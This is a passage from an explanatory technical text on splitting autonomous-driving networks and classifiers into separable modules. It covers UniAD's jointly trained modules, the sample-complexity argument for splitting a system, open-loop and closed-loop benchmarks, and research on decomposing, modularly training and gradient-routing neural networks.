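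A second group should do the same task with only the networks' outputs, so the team can tell whether the explanations helped. The test could also usefully include some pairs in which neither network has a fault, to count how often reviewers report one anyway. A high score would support using the aid for faults of that kind, in that type of network. Posts and average brightness would need separate trials, and faults that nobody thought to plant would remain untested.

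## What changes when a driving system is split into several learned parts?

A reviewer of PilotNet can compare the camera image with the steering command, but the values the network computes in between have no assigned meaning. Developers can give the reviewer more to check by splitting the system into several learned parts, such as one that finds other cars and one that plans a path. How much this helps depends on how developers train the parts and what the parts pass to each other.

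In a conventional modular system, engineers train one network for perception (detecting what is around the car), another for prediction (forecasting where other road users will go) and perhaps a third for planning (choosing the car's own path). Programmers write the interfaces between them, and some modules may be ordinary code. Stanley, the Stanford University car that won a desert race in 2005, had around thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). A perception module typically passes on a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a label such as "cyclist".

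A jointly trained system also has modules for perception, prediction and planning, each with a named output. But the modules exchange lists of learned numbers, and engineers train the modules together, so an error in the planned path can change the weights of the module that tracks other cars.

The remaining design is a single network that maps sensor data to a path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces this idea to ALVINN, a 1989 network with one hidden layer of 29 units that turned a small camera image and laser range readings into a steering direction.

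### What passes between UniAD's modules

UniAD is the standard example of joint training. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built it to plan a path from camera images without a prepared map. A later survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a conceptual turning point, because it organised all the earlier tasks around the final plan. It works in six steps:

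1. An encoder combines the images from six cameras into a grid that represents the scene from above. The grid has 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and holding 256 numbers.
2. The tracking module finds road users in the grid. It represents each one by a "query", a list of 256 numbers, and keeps the query from frame to frame. One extra query represents the car itself.
3. The mapping module does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings, using 300 queries.
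4. The motion module combines both sets of queries with the grid and forecasts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. It also updates the car's own query.
5. The occupancy module forecasts which cells will be occupied over the next two seconds.
6. The planner combines the car's own queries with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), takes more information from the grid, and produces six points for the car to follow over the next three seconds. A programmed step then shifts the points away from cells that the occupancy module expects to be full.

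This table compares what each module passes on with what a person can read. The counts follow from the sizes Hu and colleagues list.

| Module | What later steps receive | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 10,240,000 numbers | Nothing directly |
| Tracking | 256 numbers per road user, plus its position | A labelled box around each road user |
| Mapping | 76,800 numbers | A drawing of the lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area |
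| Motion | 256 numbers per road user and 1,536 for the car itself | Six forecast paths per road user |
| Occupancy | A map of occupied cells for each time step | The same map |
| Planner | 12 numbers | The same path |

Only the last two rows match. The planner never receives the boxes or the drawing of the lanes. UniAD computes these from the queries, and the motion and occupancy modules use a few of the values, such as each road user's position. A box needs only about seven numbers (three for position, three for size and one for heading), but the query behind it has 256. Nobody specified what the other numbers record. They could record that a car's indicator is flashing or that its driver has drifted over the line.

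An assessor could make good use of the occupancy map, because it is readable and affects the path. However, its forecast covers two seconds and the plan covers three, so the last second of the plan has no forecast of its own.

### The three designs against the standard's principles

The next table scores the designs against the five principles from Part 6, with UniAD as the example of joint training. The scores are judgements, since ISO sets no thresholds.

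| Principle | Separately trained modules | Jointly trained modules | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Met, down to the level of each network | Partly met, with one level of named modules | Not met |
| Component size | Partly met, since each network can still be large | Partly met, with 2.3 to 65.9 million parameters per module | Not met |
| Interface size | Met, if modules pass only boxes, lanes and paths | Not met, with up to 10.24 million numbers | No internal interfaces |
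| Cohesion | Met between modules, uncertain inside them | Partly met, since every module also serves the planner | Not met |
| Coupling | Mostly met | Not met | Not met |

The parts of a split system can still be large. UniAD has 125 million parameters, about 500 times as many as PilotNet. Its planner has only 2.5 million, but its encoder and object detector together have 65.9 million. A network of that size is still unreadable when trained separately, but separate training creates a boundary where a tester can compare the network's output with the ground truth.

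### Why the boxes in the diagram are tightly coupled

A diagram of UniAD looks like a diagram of a modular program, but its modules are much more tightly coupled, largely because of how Hu and colleagues trained them. They trained tracking and mapping alone for six passes through the data. For another 20 passes they trained all the modules together, reducing the sum of their errors:

L = L(tracking) + L(mapping) + L(motion) + L(occupancy) + L(planning).

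With this sum, training can accept slightly worse tracking in exchange for a better path.

Modules trained in this way can adapt to one another's errors. Suppose a tracker places every car two metres closer than it really is. A planner trained on its output would learn to stop two metres nearer to the reported position, and the two errors would cancel out. If another team later corrects the tracker, the tracker's test score improves, but the car now stops two metres closer to the vehicle in front. Engineers who tune a handwritten planner on a test track can make the same mistake. With a programmed interface, though, they can check the reported distance with a tape measure, which they can't do with a query because it contains no explicit distance.

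In UniAD, this adaptation is deliberate. A forecast that starts from a slightly wrong position can reach the road user's true path only by bending or accelerating unrealistically, so Hu and colleagues adjusted the motion module's training targets to fit the tracker's position estimates. This reduced the average forecasting error by 5%. It also made the motion module's correct output depend on the tracker's mistakes, so a new tracker would call for a new motion module.

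Sharing an encoder also couples the modules, because a fault in the grid can affect all of them at once. Hu and colleagues froze the encoder while training all the modules together, mainly to save memory, which also kept the planner from reshaping the grid. If developers keep training the shared part, the tasks that use it may push its parameters in conflicting directions. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) addresses such a conflict between perception and planning in a newer system, HiP-AD, by training separate parameters for the two tasks and then merging them. The results suggest this can improve both perception and driving.

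Joint training also lets information reach the planner without appearing in any named output. In one scene from Hu and colleagues, the tracker misses a car approaching an intersection at high speed and misses a stationary car in two consecutive frames. The planner's attention map, which shows how strongly it draws on each part of the grid, still has high values at both cars. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness, and it might well prevent a crash in traffic.

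An assessor has the same problem here as with the hurriedly written lane-keeping program, whose limiter has an undocumented dependence on edge pixels. If the tracker misses one car in 100, the assessor can't conclude that the planner fails to respond to one car in 100. The true figure may be lower, because the planner has another route to the information, or higher, because the planner may not respond to every car the tracker detects. The tracker's test results are therefore weak evidence of how the vehicle will behave. An attention map doesn't solve the problem, since high attention to a region does not prove that the region changed the path.

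Experiments on related systems also show that the named outputs can improve while the plan gets worse. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) tested a training method on VAD-Tiny, a small jointly trained system. The full method gave the lowest path error and the fewest collisions. Removing either of its two main components made planning worse but improved several mapping and motion forecasting scores, so a developer who chose a version by those scores would have chosen a worse planner.

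Some connections between modules may also matter less than others. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites experiments with a system called ParaDrive in which planning was more sensitive to some of the modules before it than to others, and concludes that the prediction modules don't always have to run in strict sequence. Developers might be able to remove some connections from a jointly trained system with little loss of performance, but they would have to find out which ones by experiment.

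### Can developers check a split system with fewer examples?

The best-known mathematical case for splitting, which Salay and colleagues cite, is *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016). Both worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance supplier with a commercial interest in the answer.

Suppose a system is allowed to fail on at most a fraction ε of its inputs. If it fails twice that often, testers should expect one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples, they will probably see no failures, so they can't tell whether the system meets its target. Validating an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

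Now suppose engineers build the part that avoids other vehicles so that it fails only if three detectors, using a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, all miss the same car. Call these misses z₁, z₂ and z₃. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the misses approximately independent if knowing that some detectors missed the car raises the chance that the next one also missed it by at most a factor c. Then

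P(all three miss) ≤ c³ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × P(z₃).

If each detector misses one car in a million and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could confirm such a rate by waiting for failures, but testers can measure each detector separately. For an event that never occurs in m random examples, the paper gives this bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

p ≤ 4 ln(1/δ) / m.

For three detectors, 1/δ becomes 3/δ. If testers want 99% confidence that all three miss at most one car in a billion, each detector's bound multiplied by c has to be no more than 1/1,000. That takes

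m = 1.1 × 4 × ln(300) / 0.001 ≈ 25,000

examples without a miss. By the same formula, an end-to-end system would need about 18 billion examples without a failure. The saving is exponential in the number of detectors, because each detector multiplies the failure rate by another small fraction.

Most of this gain comes from redundancy, and splitting a system doesn't automatically make it redundant. The three detectors fail together only if all of them miss. A chain of perception, prediction and planning can fail if any one of them does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua handle the complete system with a second formula, which adds up the failures of its parts:

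P(system fails) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ)] + P(system fails, given that every part works).

Here g₁ to gₖ are the failures of the k parts, and the formula holds if all the parts work at least half the time.

The argument also depends on independence. If a camera and a radar each miss one car in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same car one time in a million. If half of the radar's misses have a cause that also makes the camera miss the car, both miss one car in 2,000, and c is 500 instead of 1.1. To measure c, testers have to collect cars that one detector missed and count how often the other missed them too. If the misses are independent, testers will need about a million cars to see one joint miss, which is the amount of testing they were trying to avoid. They can justify a small c with less data only if they know something about what causes the misses, for example that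 darkness affects cameras but not radar.

Joint training makes that justification harder. If the detectors share an encoder, one poor feature can cause all of them to miss the same car.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that detectors are no more likely to miss a car in a dangerous position than a car in general. They reason that dangerous cars are close and that unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. Hu and colleagues show a counterexample among UniAD's failures. The tracker gets the size wrong for an unusual vehicle, a large trailer with a white container, that is dangerously close and fills the road.

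The last term of the second formula covers failures that happen even though every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare them to a tyre exploding and assume their probability is close to zero. But the term also includes any hazard that no part was designed to handle, such as a mattress on the road when the detectors look only for vehicles and pedestrians. Testers can bound this term only by observing the whole system, which again takes about 1/ε examples. The argument therefore works best for a narrow function with independent sensors and well-understood hazards, and much less well for driving in general.

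Later theory has made the comparison more precise, but it covers models that produce a result by repeating one kind of step T times, not driving systems. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. If the data show only the final result, as in end-to-end learning, the number can grow with T, but at most in proportion to it. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final results can be computationally hard even for simple models whose individual steps are easy to learn.

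Learning a whole task can also take fewer examples than learning its parts. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning a single step takes many examples, but learning the result of two steps takes none, because every candidate rule leads to the same result. A rough driving equivalent is a perception module that must learn to tell vans from minibuses even though the car should leave the same gap for both.

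### What a programmed interface leaves out

A labelled bounding box omits most of the information in the camera image. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* gives the example of a hidden car at night, whose presence a driver can infer from its headlights reflecting off other objects. A detector that reports only visible cars cannot pass this information on. Programmers could add a field for "possible hidden car", but they would have to anticipate the need for it, along with the many other rare clues that might matter.

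According to the same survey, engineers usually train a detector to maximise its average precision, which gives every object the same importance. A parked van 80 metres to the side counts as much as a child in front of the bumper. Joint training can correct this because it penalises the detector for mistakes that make the planned path worse. Engineers can also give nearby objects more weight in the detector's training, but they have to choose the weights themselves.

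Errors can also build up along the chain. If four modules each give an acceptable output 99% of the time, and any bad output spoils the result, the chain succeeds about 96% of the time. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that favours end-to-end learning, attributes this build-up to modules that don't pass on their uncertainty. For example, if a detector assigns a 60% probability to a lane marking but reports only "marking", the planner will treat the marking as certain. Passing on a confidence value would reduce this problem, so the lane detector in the imaginary program reports one with each curve.

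### Open-loop comparisons

Researchers test driving software in two ways. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, but its proposal doesn't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the software commands and generates new sensor data from there. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that open-loop tests are efficient and use real traffic but involve no interaction. Closed-loop tests include interaction, but the simulated traffic may behave unrealistically.

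Hu and colleagues compared several versions of UniAD in open loop on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something in the recording.

| Version | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without any named outputs | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
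| Shared features with a separate output for each task | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All modules | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The complete system had 44% fewer collisions than the planner alone. The version in which the tasks only shared features did worse than the planner alone, so adding named outputs doesn't help by itself. The planner apparently has to receive the other modules' results. None of the four versions has separately trained modules with programmed interfaces, so the table doesn't compare joint training with the conventional design.

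Open-loop path error is also a poor measure of driving. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that software can score well on open-loop benchmarks just by extrapolating the car's own motion. This weakness particularly affects results for UniAD and its successors, which researchers have commonly evaluated in open loop on nuScenes, as *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) describes.

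Open-loop measures can rank the same systems differently. On a newer set of Waymo drives, *NativeDrive* (2026) lists an average error over three seconds of 6.50 metres for UniAD and 3.19 metres for VAD, another jointly trained system. Yet UniAD has the higher preference score, 5.78 to VAD's 4.45.

Many recent papers use NAVSIM, which simulates a short stretch of driving while the other traffic follows a recording. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and includes collisions and progress. *PRIX* (2025) reports that a camera-only network trained on planning alone scored 70.4, and that the score rose with each added perception task, such as detecting other road users.

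A later paper, *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), found a much smaller benefit from including perception tasks in training. On a newer version of the score, TransFuser, an end-to-end planner, scored 83.6 with these tasks and 82.6 without them. The researchers also trained it to imitate the features of large, pretrained vision models. It scored 89.3 with perception tasks and 89.1 without them when imitating the best of these models, and 88.8 and 86.4 when imitating the worst. Perception tasks seem to matter less for driving when a network can learn good visual features from elsewhere. If so, developers may lose a practical reason to keep named outputs, and safety assessors would have to ask for them on other grounds.

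The overall NAVSIM score predicts closed-loop performance fairly well, but its collision score, the part that matters most for safety, is a weaker predictor. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, but only 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision score alone. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 versions of a model saved during training and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, perhaps because the recorded traffic can't react to the car.

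### Closed-loop comparisons

In the experiment most relevant to modularity, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's trained perception fixed and replaced its learned planner, in turn, with each of 16 handwritten planners built from textbook methods. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, nine of the 16 scored higher than the original planner. The best one raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a path that a car could physically follow, then refines it by numerical optimisation.

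UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception output, and Look concludes that the learned planner caused those crashes. An engineer could not easily reach such a conclusion about PilotNet, which has no separate planner to swap. The result also suggests that information lost at a readable interface isn't always decisive, since the textbook planner is handwritten and can't use unexplained features.

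However, the comparison favours the textbook side because it reports the best of 16 planners on the same benchmark used to compare them. UniAD's planner dates from 2023, and a more recent learned planner might win. A score of 41.8 is still low, and the test gives little evidence about the other 151 crashes, where the perception or both planners may have been at fault.

Other closed-loop studies show the risk of designing modules around open-loop scores. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the popular arrangement of perception and planning modules joined by learned features was developed mostly on open-loop data, and that improvements that do very well on such data often fail to produce robust closed-loop driving. The paper's own design, BevAD, succeeded on 72.7% of Bench2Drive's routes after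 learning only by imitation.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four end-to-end systems in the same simulated critical traffic situations as four modular ones. The two kinds failed in some similar ways and some different ones. Because the eight systems differ in much more than their architecture, the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting a system into parts. None of these experiments trains all three designs on the same data and then tests them in closed loop, so they don't show which design drives best.

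### How companies divide their systems

Companies reveal few details about their architectures, and what they do publish also serves as marketing. In 2023, Hu and colleagues classified products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as systems that share one feature extractor among several tasks. Tesla has since scrapped its older code in favour of an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained that human values had proved very difficult to express in code.

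Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as companies developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Wayve was already using this approach in 2019, when it taught a car by trial and error to follow a lane on quiet country roads. A year later it moved to city streets with a network that imitates human drivers. As described, such a network gives an assessor no intermediate outputs, but a journalist's short description isn't enough to determine what a product contains, and an end-to-end network can also report objects and lanes. For example, Waymo's research model EMMA produces planned paths, detected objects and road elements directly from camera data.

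Waymo has published more about its design than the others mentioned here. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model has three main parts. One encoder combines camera, lidar (laser scanner) and radar data, and a second, based on a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The parts exchange learned numbers, and training adjusts all the parts together, as in UniAD. But they also output readable descriptions of objects, the scene and the road layout, which Waymo uses for simulation and for checking the driving.

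*ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by Tsui (2026), shows the same mixture. The sensor encoder passes on objects and learned numbers, and the vision-language model passes on descriptions, written rationales and its own learned numbers. Salay and Czarnecki's warning about justifications applies to the written rationales, even though they may seem ideal for an inspector.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against both a large collection of specialised models and a pure end-to-end network. Waymo calls its own early collection "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain at scale, and it now prefers fewer, larger models. It also argues that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain, so it uses a separate validation layer to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who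 leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo's driving record makes that claim credible, but Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start.

Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but its 2025 description has the main model's decoder producing signals for path validation. If the layer gets its list of objects from the same encoder as the planner, both may miss the same pedestrian. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how much the layer and the planner share, and it gives no error rates for the readable outputs or sizes for the learned ones. An assessor would need this information to decide whether the validation layer counts as a separate component under ISO 26262.

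## Can a network be trained or cut into separable modules?

UniAD has named modules because its designers defined them before training. PilotNet has none. Developers who want to change one piece of such a network's behaviour usually have to retrain all of it, according to *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview by a research group that has worked on the problem since 2020. Researchers have tried both cutting trained networks into modules and changing the training so that networks are easier to divide. Nearly all of this work is on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of it aims for one module per class.

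### Cutting out one module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, cut up 16 small networks that recognise digits, letters, Japanese characters or items of clothing. Each network had ten classes and one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons, which comes to at most about 46,000 parameters. They made the module for the digit 0 in three steps, without any retraining:

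1. They ran images of zeros through the network and removed the weights of neurons that these images left switched off. They stopped before the network became too sparse to work.
2. What remained would answer "zero" to any image, because it had lost the weights that recognise other digits. They compare this to deleting the condition from an if-statement, so that the branch always runs. To fix it, they showed the network other digits and put back the weights most involved in recognising them.
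3. They merged the nine outputs for the other digits into a single "not zero" output by averaging their weights.

To classify an image, a program runs all ten modules. If exactly one module recognizes the image as its own class, the program outputs that class. Otherwise, it outputs the class of the module that gives its own class the highest probability.

The reassembled networks were on average only 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the originals. But the modules had a lot in common. Pan and Rajan measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides what two sets share by everything they contain between them:

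J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. The average for pairs of modules ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 across networks.

One variant of the method, which restored the weights for other digits before removing anything, produced much more distinct modules in 14 of the 16 networks. Their overlap fell to 0.14 or less, but accuracy fell to between 10% and 23%, where guessing would give 10%. In the other two networks, accuracy stayed above 80%, but the overlap was 0.45 and 0.54, about the same as with the other variants. At least with this method, the shared weights seem necessary for accuracy.

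Convolutional networks are harder to cut, because deleting a filter's weights for one position deletes them for every position. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) therefore recorded the positions where a filter's output stayed at zero for every image of a class, and blanked those positions in that class's module. Two modules can then use the same filters and differ only in which positions they blank. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, reassembling the modules lowered accuracy by 1.77 points on average. The largest drop was in a 32-layer network, from 85.3% to 78.6%.

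### Reusing and replacing the modules

If the modules behave like software components, a developer should be able to combine two of them into a new classifier, or replace a bad one with a good one. Pan and Rajan tried both, and this table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Experiment | Compared with | Small fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
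| Combine two modules from one network | A new network trained on the two classes | +0.03 | +2.5 |
| Combine modules from networks trained on different data | A new network trained on the two classes | −5.4 and −8.3 | −7.6, after adjusting the modules |
| Replace a module with one for the same class from another network | The modules before the replacement | −0.76 | +0.7 |

Some pairs of modules did much worse than average. Modules for "T-shirt" and "shirt" from the same network told the two apart only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance, while a network trained on just those two classes managed 84.7%. A module for the digit 1 and a module for the letter I, taken from different networks, scored 57.0%, compared with 96.3% for a network trained on just those two. Each module had learned to tell its own class from the other nine in its dataset, and the digit module's training data contained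 no letters.

The replacement results are more of a problem for safety engineering. In the small networks, the new modules came from deeper networks, most of which were more accurate than the networks being repaired. Yet by Pan and Rajan's count, accuracy rose in only 10 of 40 replacements. The voting rule could explain this. Suppose the old modules score an image of a pedestrian 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "cyclist", so the pedestrian module wins. A new cyclist module makes fewer mistakes but generally gives higher scores, and it scores the same image 0.8. The vote now goes to "cyclist", although the pedestrian module hasn't changed and the cyclist module has improved.

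Replacement worked better for a module with a clear fault. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 6,000 examples of each digit except 5, for which they used only 500. Swapping in a module for 5 from a properly trained network raised overall accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%.

Pan and Rajan also recreated a real fault in a photo app, which had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. In a convolutional network with 202 classes, replacing the gorilla module with one from a better network raised accuracy from 26.0% to 27.2%. They conclude that replacement can solve such a problem, but an average over 202 classes can't show whether the network stopped making that mistake. An assessor would want the number of people labelled as gorillas before and after the repair.

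### A stricter test near the decision boundary

Comparing accuracy is a weak way to check a decomposition. Two networks that are each right on 90 of 100 images can disagree on 20 of them, if they get different images wrong. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed checking whether the modules together make the same decisions as the original, especially on inputs where the original was nearly undecided. They measure this by the margin:

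margin = highest class score − second-highest class score.

Their test looks only at the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins. A decomposition passes if it meets three conditions:

- The reassembled modules disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs, after allowing for sampling error.
- No two modules have a Jaccard index above 0.5.
- Every module is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

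To make the modules, they froze the network and trained an on/off switch for each neuron or filter, much as Csordás and colleagues did with individual weights. They trained the switches partly on inputs very close to the decision boundary. They found these by altering an input until its label changed, then repeatedly halving the gap between the last input with the old label and the first with the new one.

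The table gives results for BERT, a small language model used here to sort short texts by topic. Wanda is an existing method for shrinking networks by removing the weights that contribute least.

| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 topics, trained switches | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| 4 topics, trained switches | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| 14 topics, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
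| 14 topics, Wanda on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |

The third row shows why the overlap condition is necessary. Wanda preserved the network's decisions almost perfectly by giving all 14 classes nearly the same module, so it did not decompose the network.

Both image networks, the convolutional ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, failed in every configuration Lee and colleagues tried. Whenever the modules became more distinct, their outputs differed more from the original network's. The researchers attribute this to image networks spreading information about each class over many shared features, whereas language models keep more of it in separate places. The explanation fits what Elhage and colleagues found about superposition, but the contrast between images and language rests on success in only one of two language tasks.

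Even the successful case has a weakness that matters for unit testing. For one of the 14 topics, the module alone disagreed with the original on 50.7% of the difficult inputs, but the complete set still passed because the other modules' scores compensated. A tester who checked that module alone would reject it, and later improvements to the other modules might stop them from compensating. UniAD's modules can adapt to one another's errors in a similar way.

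The 10% limit would also be lenient for a car. In the successful case, the decision changed on 5.2% of the difficult fifth of inputs, or about 1% of all inputs, and nobody knows in advance which decisions will change.

### Writing the weights as a sum

The methods so far give each module a subset of the network's neurons, filters or weights, which works badly if one weight takes part in several functions. Parameter decomposition instead writes the complete list of weights as a sum of components:

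W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that searches for components that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any single input. Each component has its own value for every weight, so two components can each contribute part of the same weight.

The earlier example of superposition shows what this could achieve. That network stored a pedestrian, a cyclist and a traffic cone in two hidden values. Its table of weights splits into three:

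| Component | Weights into hidden value 1 (p, c, t) | Weights into hidden value 2 (p, c, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cyclist | 0, −½, 0 | 0, √3/2, 0 |
| Cone | 0, 0, −½ | 0, 0, −√3/2 |
| Sum (the original network) | 1, −½, −½ | 0, √3/2, −√3/2 |

If the image contains only a cyclist, the network needs only the second component. Dividing the network by neurons would fail, because each hidden value carries information about both the cyclist and the cone.

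The components are easier to name than the neurons, but they still interfere with each other because they write to the same two hidden values.

So far the evidence comes from very small networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports experiments on three toy models, including a model of superposition and one with functions spread across layers. It lists the amount of computation and the method's sensitivity to its settings among the things to improve. For example, PilotNet has 252,219 parameters, and splitting it into 100 components would mean fitting about 25 million numbers, because each component has a value for every parameter.

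### Training for cohesion and coupling

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could make networks easier to cut by penalising neurons that are active for more than one class during training. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, had already done something very similar with convolutional networks. They added two penalties to the usual training error and named them after the principles in software engineering:

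L = L(classification) + α × L(cohesion) + β × L(coupling).

To calculate the penalties, they attached a small extra layer to each convolutional layer. For every image, it produces a mask, a list with one number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 for each filter. The network multiplies each filter's output by its number, so a zero switches the filter off for that image. The similarity of two masks u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

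cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|).

This is 1 if the masks have the same proportions and 0 if they have no filter in common. For N classes, the penalties are

L(cohesion) = 1 − (s₁ + … + s_N) / N,

L(coupling) = the sum of d(h, i) over all pairs of classes, divided by N(N − 1)/2.

Here sᵢ is the average similarity between two images of class i, and d(h, i) is the average similarity between an image of class h and one of class i. Training therefore rewards the network for using the same filters within a class and different filters for different classes.

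Take a network with four filters, two classes and two training images of each:

| Image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cyclist B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Every mask has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. The two pedestrians have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the two cyclists have a similarity of 0.64. The cohesion penalty is therefore 1 − (0.96 + 0.64)/2 = 0.20. The four pedestrian-cyclist pairs have similarities of 0, 0.36, 0 and 0.48, so the coupling penalty is their average, 0.21. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, which Qi and colleagues used for one of their networks, the two penalties add 0.10 + 0.315 = 0.415 to the training error. The coupling penalty would fall to zero if Cyclist B stopped using filter 2.

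After training, a module keeps each filter that more than 90% of its class's images use. The pedestrian module gets filters 1 and 2. The cyclist module gets only filter 3, because filters 2 and 4 each served just one of the two cyclists. The modules share no filters, but the cyclist module has lost one that Cyclist B relied on. In a real network, the pedestrian module would also lose a filter that only 5% of pedestrians need, perhaps those in wheelchairs. Qi and colleagues set the threshold to keep random variation from filling the modules with unnecessary filters. A safety team would have to show that the discarded filters were unnecessary.

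### What modular training costs

Qi and colleagues compared their method with CNNSplitter, an earlier tool that cuts networks into modules after ordinary training. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) describes the tool, which searches for good modules with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The figures are averages over two small networks and two image sets, one of everyday objects and one of house numbers. Overlap is the average Jaccard index for pairs of modules.

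| | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, then CNNSplitter | Modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.66% | 89.77% | 91.53% |
| Filters kept per module | No modules | 56.76% | 14.58% |
| Overlap between modules | No modules | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Total time | 53 minutes | 229 minutes | 108 minutes |

Modular training lowers accuracy by about one percentage point and doubles the training time, which a carmaker could probably accept. But the 91.53% is the accuracy of the complete network, before it is cut into modules. To reuse some of the modules, Qi and colleagues merge them, add a new output layer and train the result for a few more passes through the data. This produces a newly trained network, which the developer has to test again.

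Larger networks gave similar results, with an average loss of 1.05 points and an overlap of 0.24. Each module kept 20.5% of the filters, and all ten together kept 83%. The ten shares add up to 205%, so the average filter in use serves about two and a half classes. That is much better than an ordinary network, where most filters serve every class, but changing one filter would still usually affect more than one module.

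The cohesion score measures whether images of a class use the same filters, so a network that used every filter for every image would score a perfect 1. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary networks score highly for this reason. The score therefore can't show that a module serves a single function, and only the low overlap gives any sign of that here.

Modular training might also solve the problem that Lee and colleagues found with image networks, since they trained their networks in the ordinary way and froze them before cutting. The average overlap of 0.24 and the small modules suggest that modularly trained networks could meet Lee and colleagues' structural conditions. It is unknown whether the cut modules would also agree with the complete network near the boundary, because Qi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement.

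### Choosing where the network learns something

Gradient routing gives developers more control over how to divide the network. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method in which developers decide which examples may adjust which parts. If g is the gradient for a weight, meaning how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and η is the step size, the simplest form of the update is

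change in weight = −η × m × g.

The developer sets m to 1 if the example may train that weight and to 0 if it may not. Values in between are possible.

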